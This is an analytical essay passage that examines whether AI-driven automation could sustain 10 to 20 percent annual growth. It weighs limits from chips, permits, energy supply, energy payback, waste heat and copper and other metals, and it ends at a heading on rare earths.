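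Some tasks may take much longer to automate than others. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the automation of new tasks had stopped in 1950, US businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth between then and 2023. Improving machines at tasks they already performed added little, because the tasks that people still performed limited production.

Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear could move to the tasks that remain. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, which would take 21 years at 15 percent a year. This depends on people being able to learn the remaining tasks, and the argument is weaker the more tasks people still have to do. If they had to do a third of the work, production could only triple, which would take about eight years at the same rate.

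Binder's growth rates depend mainly on automating factories, construction, mines and utilities. Whether AI can also replace lawyers or babysitters has little effect on how fast industry can multiply, though it could greatly affect GDP.

### Chips

Every robot in this economy needs computing power, and advanced chips are unusually hard to make. A new chip plant takes years to build and tune, and one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Some readers of Binder's series suspected that chip production could not double every year.

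The user djbinder argued in a reply that chips make up too little of the required capital to be the bottleneck, even with pessimistic cost estimates, and that chipmakers could make up for long lead times by expanding production. He also acknowledged that he had not studied the problem in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger industry in his data. Input-output tables generally have this weakness because they treat each industry's output as interchangeable. They could show plenty of machinery even if a chip plant could not get the one machine it needed.

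A rough count supports Binder, if his estimate of the computing required is right. At one server for every 30 robots running around the clock, 20 million robots would need about 5 million AI chips like Nvidia's H100. Chipmakers already sell millions of comparable chips a year. But plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain extend to about a hundred times Carlsmith's central figure. At that level, the robots alone would need 500 million chips, and the AI systems that do office work would need additional chips. The amount of computing a competent robot requires therefore matters more here than the current price of chips. Binder accepts that a requirement a thousand times his estimate could slow growth considerably, though he expects computing costs to fall quickly.

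### Investment and permits

Binder assumes a planner who doesn't need to find customers. In a market economy, firms build factories only if they expect someone to buy the output, and Moll and Imas consider weak demand one of the main reasons to doubt rapid growth. Binder replies that competition would force companies and countries to reinvest. In his example, two equal economies can each grow at a rate of 0.8, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. A government worried about its neighbour's drones and missiles would therefore have a strong reason to reinvest more.

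This is more convincing for governments than for consumers, who may prefer to spend their new wealth. But the forecast does not require extreme thrift. In Binder's model, if people consumed 80 percent of output, roughly what Americans do now, energy output would still double in under six years, growing more than 12 percent a year, before allowing for construction delays. Realistic delays would lower that somewhat, so saving at today's rate would put energy growth near the bottom of Amodei's range or a little below it.

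Permits could do more to slow the early years. In the third part of the series, Binder assumes that AI removes all the time now spent on regulation and that robots build as fast as the best current projects. Anyone who has followed the construction of a power line will find this hard to believe. He gives a simple formula for a one-product economy in which new capital starts work after a delay of τ years:

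g = a · e^(−gτ)

where a is the growth rate without the delay. At a rate of 0.79, a one-year delay lowers growth to 0.49. To bring it down to 15 percent a year, the delay would have to exceed 12 years, or seven if people consumed half of the output.

Few projects leave finished equipment idle for that long. Waiting for a permit ties up very little capital, and a company can apply for its next ten sites while it builds the first. This helps explain why Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which introduces an interview with Binder, describes annual doubling as possible even under "heavy regulation". Applying early works only once growth is under way and officials are willing to approve a growing number of projects. At the start there is no stock of approved sites, so a five-year wait for permits would delay the first doubling by up to five years, and the doubling would not happen at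 all if the permits were never granted.

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the process but doubts that regulation can stop it everywhere. An automated industry could operate almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable, so he expects that some country would allow it. That country would not have to be large to raise world growth substantially. If it started with 5 percent of world output and doubled its production every two years, while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, world growth would pass 15 percent after about seven years. The country would then be producing about a third of world output. Unless it had become more efficient, it would need about 11 times as much energy and raw material as at the start, and it would have to find them at home or buy them from countries that had chosen not to expand.

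## Energy supply, energy payback and waste heat

World energy use grew by 1.3 percent in 2025. If energy use keeps its historical relationship with income, GDP growth of 10 to 20 percent would require energy supply to grow by roughly 7 to 14 percent a year, five to ten times the 2025 rate. Energy also takes longer to double than any other important industry in Binder's model of an automated economy. If physical limits rule out growth this fast, energy supply is one of the most likely limits.

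### How fast supply grows now

Growth differs enormously between energy sources. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) gives the changes over the past decade, which work out at these annual rates:

| Source | Growth over ten years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 6% | 0.6% |
| Oil | 9% | 0.9% |
| Natural gas | 21% | 1.9% |
| Wind and solar | 400% (fivefold) | 17.5% |

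Wind and solar have therefore grown at a rate near the top of Amodei's range for ten years. But they started from a small base, and the rest of the economy supplied the steel, glass and labour, so their growth doesn't show that total energy supply could grow as fast.

Most of the recent growth came from solar power. The world added 605 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025, 12 percent more than the year before, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). China installed 368 GW, the European Union 68.7, India 48.3 and the United States 43.1. China and the United States can buy or make much the same panels, so the eightfold difference between them probably reflects policy, cost and demand more than physics.

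A solar panel's capacity is its output in full sun, and its average output is much lower. The IEA reports that solar generation rose by 600 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or an average of about 0.07 TW. This was the largest increase from any source in a single year, apart from recoveries after crises, and it accounted for about 70 percent of the growth in electricity supply. Battery capacity grew even faster, as companies added almost 110 GW, around 40 percent more than they added in 2024.

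These numbers are small compared with what the forecast requires. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. A 10 percent increase in one year would require another 2,860 TWh, nearly five times the record solar increase. If all other sources stayed constant and annual solar additions kept growing by 12 percent a year, total electricity supply would take about 28 years to reach 10 percent annual growth. If additions grew by 30 percent a year instead, it would take about seven.

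Official forecasts are far below this. The IEA projects that electricity demand will grow by 3.6 percent a year until 2030, adding about 1,100 TWh annually, as Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports. That is 50 percent more than the average annual increase over the past decade. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that solar output will rise by about 600 TWh again in 2026, so even the annual increase in solar output has levelled off for now. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) projects that electricity demand will grow at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy demand.

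However, these forecasts estimate probable demand, not how fast supply could grow. China's electricity generation grew by 12 percent a year in the 2000s.

### Data centres

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This is an average of 55 GW, or 1.7 percent of the world's electricity and less than 0.3 percent of its energy. Consumption grew by 17 percent that year across all data centres and by 50 percent in AI-focused ones. The report projected 950 TWh for 2030. The IEA's later *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

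Data centres' electricity use would have to grow 15.6 percent a year to go from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years. They would still account for only about a tenth of the growth in world electricity use over that period. The world can easily generate this much extra power, but data centres are concentrated in a few places. Fewer than 100 large planned AI projects add up to 50 GW, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same *Outlook*. In some of the main markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the current peak demand of the whole market.

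The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Total consumption still rises because more people use AI and they use it for harder tasks. Generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. A forecast of AI's power needs that considers only efficiency is therefore likely to be too low.

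### Which delays are physical

More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for a grid connection, according to ESG News' *IEA Forecasts Renewables And Nuclear To Reach 50% Of Power Mix*. This is over four times the solar capacity the world built in 2025, although the queue also contains batteries and large customers such as data centres. The IEA considers grids the biggest single constraint on the energy transition.

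Much of this delay is administrative, because grid companies have to study each application, decide who pays for any new equipment and get approval for new lines. Particle.news' *IEA Says the Age of Electricity Has Arrived* reports that regulatory changes and better connection technology could together connect more than 1,000 GW of the stalled projects. The rest presumably need new lines and substations. Local opposition to data centres and an overload of planning applications add to the delay.

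Other delays come from past investment decisions. Orders for gas turbines jumped by 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers cannot keep up. They could build more factories, but a factory pays for itself only if orders stay high for years. Transformers and power electronics pose a similar problem, because AI servers need ever more power in the same space and a few producers, notably in China, control some of the inputs. Annual grid investment must also rise by 50 percent by 2030 just to meet the demand the IEA forecasts, according to an IEA official quoted by the energy news outlet Enlit. Electricity growth of 10 percent would require adding 2.6 times as much supply in the first year as that forecast implies, and grid spending would probably have to rise by a similar factor.

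The remaining limits are physical. Existing factories can make only so many turbines a year, and someone has to build new factories, string power lines and install transformers. American data centre developers cannot avoid these limits simply by spending more. Many plan to generate their own power from gas, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. These projects also have to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than they need, in case some of it fails, and they need the same scarce turbines as everyone else.

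These bottlenecks in energy supply look temporary, because abundant robots could shorten the physical delays and investors who expected 15 percent growth would have good reason to pay for new factories. But they are a serious reason to doubt that supply could grow by 10 percent a year immediately, since the factories that make the equipment would have to expand first.

### How far fossil fuels could go

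Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so an industrial boom would probably begin with them. An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much industrial growth they could support. People have extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil so far. Binder estimates that about a third of this, or 500 billion barrels, was used to build the structures and equipment that exist today. The rest went to cars, heating and other everyday uses.

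Doubling the capital stock would therefore take about 500 billion more barrels. Transport, chemicals and other uses would raise the total to 700 to 1,000 billion during the expansion. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, so one doubling is possible, though the last barrels would be expensive. Expanding the capital stock fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, more than remain. At 15 percent annual growth, the capital stock would double in five years and grow fivefold in less than 12.

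Gas would last longer. People have used only 16 percent of the recoverable total, compared with 51 percent for oil:

| | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Needed to double the capital stock | Needed for five times | Needed for ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 700–1,000 | 2,500–3,500 | out of reach |
| Gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 75 | 300 | 675 |

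Coal is more abundant than either. Binder puts recoverable resources at more than 10,000 billion tonnes, of which people have mined about 400 billion. Miners would have to work deeper and thinner seams, and he expects each tonne to need four times as much capital in an economy ten times the present size.

The oil estimate depends on what counts as recoverable. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses an IEA figure of 6,160 billion barrels, four times Binder's. That would be enough for a fivefold expansion, but it counts resources, which include deposits that are unprofitable to extract at today's prices. Binder also assumes that new capital would take as much oil to build as old capital did. Trucks and machines that could run on electricity burned much of that oil, so a shortage would force industry to change its equipment but would not necessarily stop growth.

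Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to about 644,000 exajoules, 90 percent of it from coal. That would last 980 years at the present rate of use, but 48 years if energy use grew by 10 percent a year and 35 years if it grew by 15 percent. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, cites an estimate that burning all fossil fuels would raise carbon dioxide in the air from 425 to about 2,000 parts per million and warm the planet by 4 to 10°C. The damage to the climate would therefore give a fast-growing economy strong reasons to abandon fossil fuels long before they ran out.

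Fuel supplies can also fail for political reasons. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that the closure of oil and gas routes in the 2026 Hormuz crisis caused what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. Many governments have responded by electrifying faster and relying more on domestic sources. But the IEA's main scenarios have hardly changed, and in them renewables become the world's largest energy source only in the early 2040s.

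### Running the economy on electricity

Replacing fuel with electricity reduces the energy the economy needs, because engines lose most of their fuel's energy as heat and electric motors lose very little. Binder assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel. This is reasonable for vehicles but optimistic for furnaces, where burning fuel produces useful heat directly.

The disadvantage is that solar panels and batteries need more equipment per unit of energy than oil wells and gas power stations. Binder rebuilt his model with each energy source in turn supplying the whole economy. The rates below use projected 2030 costs and emergency utilisation, and leave out construction delays and consumption:

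| Energy supply | Maximum continuous rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as today | 0.79 | 120% |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 97% |
| Wind | 0.65 | 92% |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times as much capital | 0.58 | 79% |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 65% |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 57% |

Switching to solar power and batteries would cut the maximum rate from 0.79 to 0.45. With 2023 costs, it would fall to 0.37, or 45 percent a year. If construction delays and consumption slowed this economy about as much as they slow the others in Binder's model, it would grow at a rate of roughly 0.2, or 22 percent a year, just above Amodei's range.

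Even that figure is uncertain, because the model leaves out some of the storage and the extra power lines that would be needed. A four-hour battery doesn't last through the night, so factories that ran around the clock on solar power alone would need more storage. But wind, nuclear power and some remaining gas could cover much of the night, and some industrial processes could run only when the sun shone.

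### Energy payback time

Energy systems take energy to build. Makers of solar panels have to melt silicon, smelt aluminium and produce glass before the panels deliver any energy. The energy payback time is how long a system takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

This sets a speed limit. If T is the payback time in years and all the energy goes into building more of the same system, supply can grow at a continuous rate of at most

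g = 1 / T

With a payback time of one year, energy supply could grow at a rate of 1, or 172 percent a year. No economy could actually do this, because it would have no energy left for anything else. A more useful version gives the share of energy output that must go into expansion at a chosen growth rate:

share = g · T

| Growth in energy supply per year | Payback time of 1.6 years | Payback time of 1 year | Payback time of 10 days |
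|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 22% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 29% | 18% | 0.5% |

Replacing worn-out equipment takes more energy on top of this.

Present-day silicon panels in large solar farms pay back their energy in about a year. Binder's tables give 1.6 years for an all-solar electricity industry, counting everything its suppliers use. At that value, energy supply could grow at a rate of at most 0.64 per year. The maximum for the whole economy is 0.48 per year, so electricity is nearly the limiting factor. In today's economy, the oil and gas industry replaces the oil and gas used to make its equipment in about 40 days, which helps explain why the modeled economy grows so much faster on fossil fuels.

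Energy payback time would make annual growth of 10 to 20 percent harder but would not rule it out. An economy that expanded its solar supply by 15 percent a year would use 14 to 22 percent of its energy to build more. This would leave less for the rest of the economy, although much of the energy used for expansion would go into steel, machinery and construction that count as investment in GDP. If an energy source had a payback time of seven years, expanding it by 15 percent a year would take its entire output.

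### A solar panel that lasts one year

Binder estimates that a solar power system designed purely for rapid growth, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could have a payback time of about ten days. Across his designs, the payback time ranges from under two days, with no storage or long-distance lines, to six weeks.

He achieves this mostly by using less material. Ordinary panels have heavy glass and frames to survive outdoors for 25 years, but Binder's panel only has to last one year, so it can be a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Robots roll it out over the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Sunlight is turned into electricity by two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries made mainly from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it to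 the factories.

If a system takes ten days to generate the energy used to build it, rebuilding it every year takes less than 3 percent of its output. For a panel that lasts 25 years and takes one year to generate that energy, the share is 4 percent. Binder's design would therefore save energy even in an economy that did not grow, provided that the labour to replace it was almost free.

The design rests on several assumptions:

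- Robots do all the work, and the factories stand close together with almost no waiting between steps.
- Perovskite panels reach about 25 percent efficiency in mass production and survive a year outdoors. The best laboratory cells of this kind have reached 28 percent, but companies do not yet make them at scale.
- The batteries' catalyst lasts a year, although experiments have shown only a few hundred hours. The batteries return about 55 percent of the energy that goes in, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries.
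- The panels lie in sunny places that receive an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night.

Binder used Claude to help develop the design and size the factories, so many of the component figures are calculations that nobody has tested in a real plant. He advises against taking the precise numbers too seriously. He considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy needed is spread over many materials, so no single error would change the total much. An error in the panels' lifetime could matter more. If the panels failed after a month, a third of their output would go into replacing them.

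The energy used to build factories slows growth further. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a new smelter has little time to make up for the energy used to build it. After accounting for this energy and for construction time, Binder finds that energy supply could still double in about 10 to 23 days. Other industries would then become the bottleneck, especially those that make robots, vehicles and chips through long supply chains.

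The forecast does not depend on a design as extreme as Binder's. His system would have to perform about 35 times worse than he calculates before its payback time was as long as that of today's panels, which already allow growth of 20 percent. His design matters mainly as evidence against the argument that energy payback puts a low physical limit on growth. Present payback times reflect a choice to build things that last, and engineers could choose shorter-lived designs that repay their energy faster if energy were scarce and labour cheap.

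### When waste heat starts to matter

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion warms its brakes and the air, and a computer turns its electricity into heat almost immediately. The Earth has to radiate this heat into space, and it radiates faster only when it gets warmer.

The world uses about 20 TW, and the Earth's surface is 510 trillion square metres. This is 0.04 watts per square metre, too little to affect the global climate much. By comparison, the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps a little over 2 watts per square metre. Human heat release reaches 1 watt per square metre when energy use reaches 510 TW, or 25.5 times the present level. At a growth rate g, that takes ln 25.5 / ln(1 + g) years:

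| Growth in energy use per year | Years until 1 watt per square metre (510 TW) | Years until 10 watts per square metre (5,100 TW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 58 |
| 15% | 23 | 40 |
| 20% | 18 | 30 |

Waste heat of one watt per square metre would warm the Earth by about 0.3°C before feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably double or triple the warming. Ten watts per square metre would warm it by about 3°C before feedbacks, which would be a disaster on top of the warming from carbon dioxide. Energy use therefore couldn't keep growing at these rates on Earth for much more than a few decades, at least if the energy came from fuels.

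If energy use rose in proportion to GDP, output would be 25 times its present level when heat release reached 1 watt per square metre. If energy use instead rose by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of GDP growth, as it has historically, output would be about 100 times its present level, which would take 33 years to reach at 15 percent annual growth. Waste heat is a strong reason to think that rapid physical growth must end this century, but it gives almost no reason to doubt that output could grow by 15 percent a year for a decade or two.

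Solar power adds less heat to the planet than fuels do. Using coal, uranium or the hydrogen in a fusion reactor releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so it adds new heat. Sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A solar panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat later and somewhere else.

Solar panels add some heat because they are usually darker than the ground they cover. Suppose a panel absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight and turns 25 percent into electricity. On farmland that absorbs 80 percent, it adds 10 units of heat for every 25 units of electricity. On bright desert that absorbs 60 percent, it adds 30. A power station that turned 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity would release 62.5 units of heat to supply the same amount. In these examples, solar power would add between a sixth and a half as much heat as fuel. At 15 percent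 growth, that would delay any given level of warming by roughly 5 to 13 years.

### Two forecasts of boiling oceans

Naudé, an economist, argues that superintelligence could end civilisation within about 26 years of its invention because of the waste heat from energy use. He extends a calculation by Murphy, in which energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year and heats the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. Naudé assumes instead that superintelligence raises GDP growth to 35 percent a year and that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast. The Earth absorbs about 121,500 TW of sunlight. A surface at 100°C would radiate 2.8 times as much heat as one at today's average of 15°C, so people would have to release about 220,000 TW of heat to reach that temperature.

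This should give energy growth of 31.5 percent a year, but he mistakenly writes 35 percent in the final step. With his own assumptions, the answer is about 30 years, a figure he also gives elsewhere in the paper. The error matters less than the 35 percent growth rate, which is far above Amodei's range. The table applies his method to slower growth, treating all rates as continuous as he does:

| GDP growth | Energy growth per 1% of GDP growth | Energy growth | Years until the oceans boil |
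|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (Naudé) | 0.9% | 31.5% | 30 |
| 20% | 0.9% | 18% | 52 |
| 15% | 0.9% | 13.5% | 70 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 9% | 105 |
| 15% | 0.7% | 10.5% | 90 |

Naudé describes the 0.9 as a correlation between energy use and GDP. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how much one rises when the other does, so it is the wrong number to multiply GDP growth by. Energy use could be perfectly correlated with GDP while growing only half as fast. A multiplier of 0.9 is still plausible for an industrial boom, since China's energy use grew by about 0.9 percent for each 1 percent of GDP growth between 2000 and 2010.

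Energy demand is much less likely to rise in step with GDP if the growth comes from software and services. The IEA, working with the OECD, estimated that the extra growth from AI would increase energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent by 2035. Most of that economic growth would be in knowledge-intensive services and in rich countries, where extra output takes less energy. The estimate assumes gradual adoption of AI and no boom in robot-built factories, so it is of little use for predicting energy demand under full automation.

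The greater weakness of Naudé's forecast is how far it extrapolates. For the oceans to boil, energy use would have to rise 12,000-fold, and output about 35,000-fold at his ratio. Nobody who predicts 10 to 20 percent growth has claimed that it could last that long on Earth. As Naudé notes, the heat would make the planet unliveable well before then, which would give people strong reason to stop. His claim that completely clean energy would not help is wrong for solar power. Even if panels covered the whole planet and nothing reflected any sunlight, the same formula gives an average temperature of about 42°C, which would be lethal in most places but would not boil the oceans.

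Nachtrieb, of the MIT Sloan School, and Smith, of the space company Blue Origin, also calculate when growing energy use would run into physical limits. They write the time to each limit as

t = k / r

where r is the continuous growth rate of energy demand and k measures how far away the limit is. Because k is the logarithm of a ratio, a limit that is a thousand times higher adds only 6.9 to it. At 15 percent growth, that buys 46 years.

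| Limit | k | Years at 10% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 9.1 | 91 | 61 |
| Waste heat boils the oceans | 10.0 | 100 | 67 |
| All deuterium in the oceans, used for fusion | about 22 | 216 | 147 |
| The Sun's entire output | 30.6 | 306 | 204 |

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, holds over twenty million times as much energy as the estimated coal, oil, gas and uranium combined. At 15 percent annual growth, it would last about four times as long as those fuels, and the waste heat from using it would boil the oceans 80 years before it ran out.

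Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15 percent growth rate from the recent growth of data centres, whereas Naudé derives energy growth from GDP. They apply this rate to the world's entire energy use from the start, but data centres use less than 0.3 percent of that energy. If only data centres' energy use grew by 15 percent a year, their heat would take about 106 years to boil the oceans instead of 67. Data centres also seem unlikely to keep growing at that rate for a century. Nachtrieb and Smith expect that higher electricity prices and more efficient computing could slow the growth of AI before it reaches any of these limits.

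Their own proposal is to collect solar power in space. This would get around the limit on sunlight, but it would avoid heating the Earth only if people also used the energy in space. Power beamed down from orbit would add heat to the planet, just as fusion would.

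## Metals, ore grades and rare earths

An industrial boom would need metal for its power lines, machines and robots. Of the metals industry uses in bulk, copper comes closest to meeting the premises of the argument that physical limits would constrain growth. Rare earths pose a different problem because one country controls most of the supply.

### Reserves and resources

Reserves are deposits that companies can mine profitably at today's prices with today's methods. Resources also include known deposits that are not yet profitable to mine, and some estimates add deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* describes reserves as the "working inventory" of mining companies. Exploration costs money, and ore that a company will not mine for 50 years adds little to the company's value today, so companies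 look for more when they expect to need it.

People often estimate how long a metal will last by dividing its reserves by annual production. This often underestimates the time left, because companies keep finding ore and turning resources into reserves. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025) put world copper reserves at 980 million tonnes. Its next annual summary, *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), gives the same total, although miners extracted about 23 million tonnes in the meantime. Estimates for individual countries changed much more. Peru's reserves fell from 100 to 85 million tonnes, while those of the smaller producers rose from 180 to 210 million.

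The same division can also give an answer that is far too long, because it assumes that production never grows, that the last tonne is as easy to mine as the first, and that governments will let companies mine every deposit.

### How long copper would last

At 23 million tonnes a year, reserves of 980 million tonnes last 43 years. If production P grows at a rate g, a stock S lasts

n = ln(1 + g · S / P) / ln(1 + g)

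years. At 15 percent growth, that is only 14 years. The table repeats the calculation for the larger stocks that Flanagan reports from a USGS assessment of the copper left in the ground in 2015:

| Copper in the ground | Constant production | 10% growth | 15% growth | 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves (980 million tonnes) | 43 years | 17 years | 14 years | 12 years |
| All identified deposits (1,500 million tonnes) | 65 years | 21 years | 17 years | 14 years |
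| Identified and undiscovered deposits (5,000 million tonnes) | 217 years | 33 years | 25 years | 21 years |

At 15 percent annual growth, five times as much copper would last only 11 years longer. But a decade of growth at that rate would use about 470 million tonnes, less than half of today's reserves. On these figures, the copper in the ground is enough for ten years of 15 percent growth but may not be enough for thirty.

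Binder's estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is harsher. It assumes that doubling the capital stock takes another 800 million tonnes of copper, about as much as people have ever mined, because nearly all of that copper is still in use in buildings, machines and cables. Mining now adds only about 3 percent a year to the copper in use. For that stock to grow by 15 percent a year, mines would have to supply 120 million tonnes in the first year, five times their present production. If that growth continued, today's reserves would last less than six years, and all the copper in the table's last row would last about 14.

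No boom would start that abruptly, and output could grow without every kind of capital growing at the same rate. But the calculation does show a weakness in the usual calculation, which starts from production in a slow-growing economy. If new factories and power lines need as much copper as old ones, copper production would at first have to grow faster than the economy.

### Recycling and aluminium

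Scrap supplies about 30 percent of the copper used in the United States, according to Flanagan, but most of it is waste from factories that make copper products. Of the 920,000 tonnes recovered in 2025, only 160,000 tonnes, or about 5 percent of supply, came from old products.

Rapid growth would make old products an even smaller source of metal, although recycling can sustain a large economy that has stopped growing. Suppose copper products last 30 years. If copper use has grown by 3 percent a year, the products people now throw away contain 41 percent as much copper as manufacturers need. If it has grown by 15 percent a year, doubling about every five years, they contain 1.5 percent.

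Aluminium is a better substitute for copper. It has 61 percent of copper's conductivity and a third of its density, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current needs about 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs half as much. Binder notes that most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those with copper, which is a modest drawback in a factory but a more serious one in a robot's arm.

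Making aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. Replacing all the copper mined in a year with half its weight in aluminium would take about 170 TWh for smelting, or 0.6 percent of the world's electricity. Flanagan also lists substitutes for many of copper's other uses, such as plastic for water pipes, optical fibre for telephone cables and steel or titanium for heat exchangers.

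Buyers could also afford to pay much more for the copper they cannot replace. At the July 2026 price of about $13,500 a tonne, a year's mine production is worth around $310 billion, less than 0.3 percent of world GDP. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* puts copper at 10 to 15 percent of the price of transformers and power cables, which implies that they would cost 20 to 30 percent more if the copper price tripled. That would hurt manufacturers but leave the products affordable, and it would give engineers a strong reason to switch to aluminium.

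### What happens as ore gets poorer

Ore grade is the percentage of an ore that is the wanted metal. At a grade of 0.5 percent, miners must dig up, crush and grind 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, even if they lose none of it. At 0.25 percent, they must process 400 tonnes. The mill then separates out a powder that is about 30 percent copper and sends it to a smelter. This powder has the same composition whatever ore it came from, so poor ore makes mining and milling more expensive but does not affect smelting.

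Binder assumes that the capital and energy used in mining rise in proportion to the amount of rock, so halving the ore grade doubles the capital and energy needed for the same amount of metal. One of the two studies he cites, covering 34 metals, implies a smaller increase in energy use, about 50 percent across the whole supply chain when the grade halves. The other covered only mining and milling and found a more than proportional increase, because mills have to grind poorer ore more finely to free the metal.

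Average copper grades have fallen from roughly 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, as miners used up the richest deposits. *Acid test*, a Mining.com article on the copper chapter of the IEA's 2026 outlook, puts the decline since 1991 at 40 percent, which means miners must process about two-thirds more ore for each tonne of copper. The decline has been gradual, and miners have so far kept up.

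The energy needed to extract a metal might not keep rising gradually as ore grades fall. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two different forms. In ores, copper forms its own minerals, and a mill can separate the grains from the rest of the rock. In ordinary rock, individual copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, so extracting them means destroying the crystals chemically. Skinner expected little copper at grades in between. The suspected boundary for copper is a grade of about 0.1 percent, and Binder reports that the energy needed may jump 100- to 1,000-fold below it.

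At a typical 50 gigajoules per tonne, world copper production uses about 0.2 percent of the world's energy. Producing a hundred times as much copper would take 18 percent of the world's current energy use, and producing a thousand times as much would take almost twice the current total. If Skinner was right, people would give up most uses of newly mined copper long before they mined ordinary rock for it. Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium and titanium are common enough that geologists expect no such barrier.

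### Estimates for individual metals

Binder estimates how much more capital mines would need per tonne of metal if the economy were larger and used metals in the same proportions as today:

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Aluminium | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Copper | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
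| Nickel | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Rare earths (for dysprosium) | 1.7 times | 4.0 times | 7.0 times |

These estimates leave out better technology, substitution and mining on the sea floor.

The figures for iron and aluminium are plausible. The best iron ores contain only about twice as much iron as the worst that companies mine, so falling grades cannot raise costs much. Known iron ore resources exceed 800 billion tonnes, and annual production is 2.5 billion. Aluminium makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust, and when the best ore runs short, producers could turn to clay and other common materials. Most of the metal that a machine-building economy needs is steel, so abundant iron considerably weakens the argument that physical limits would constrain growth.

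The copper estimates become less reliable as the economy grows. Binder's estimate of 1.4 for a doubling of the economy rests on good evidence, because the extra 800 million tonnes of copper needed is less than today's reserves. A fivefold economy would need another 3,200 million tonnes, more than twice what the USGS counts in identified deposits. Binder gives identified resources as 2,100 million tonnes, but Flanagan explains that this includes 600 million already mined. The survey of ore grades that Binder cites covers only 1,778 million tonnes, so the estimate of 2.0 for a fivefold economy is an extrapolation well beyond the survey's range.

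An economy ten times the present size would need about 7,200 million tonnes of new copper, far more than the 5,000 million that the USGS expects to exist in all deposits, discovered and undiscovered. In Binder's extrapolation, miners would by then be working ore with 0.15 percent copper, below the roughly 0.2 percent that he considers the practical limit for ordinary milling. He acknowledges that the extrapolation probably breaks down there. Such an economy would have to use much less copper per unit of capital, and a cost multiplier of 3.3 understates how difficult that change would be.

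Binder's multipliers also cover only the effect of poorer ore. According to *Acid test*, the capital cost of expanding existing copper mines has risen by 65 percent since 2020, more than he expects from a doubling of the whole economy. Ore grades cannot have fallen enough in six years to explain that. Still, copper mining is such a small part of heavy industry that even a 20-fold increase in its capital needs hardly slowed growth in his model.

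Nickel has the worst distribution of grades among the major metals, with only 1.7 percent of resources in the richest tenth of deposits, compared with 15 to 20 percent for iron and zinc. Nickel reserves of 130 million tonnes would last 35 years at present production and 13 years if production grew 15 percent a year. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific floor, holds an estimated 270 million tonnes more in loose lumps of metal-rich rock. No company had mined these commercially by 2025, mainly because the International Seabed Authority had not finished its rules for seabed mining.

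Some scarce metals matter only for particular products. Cobalt comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, so its supply cannot grow on its own, but many batteries now contain none. Iridium production is harder to expand and totals only 7 or 8 tonnes a year worldwide. One type of machine for making hydrogen needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt, so a year's supply would be enough for less than 20 GW, but another type needs none.

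### Rare earths

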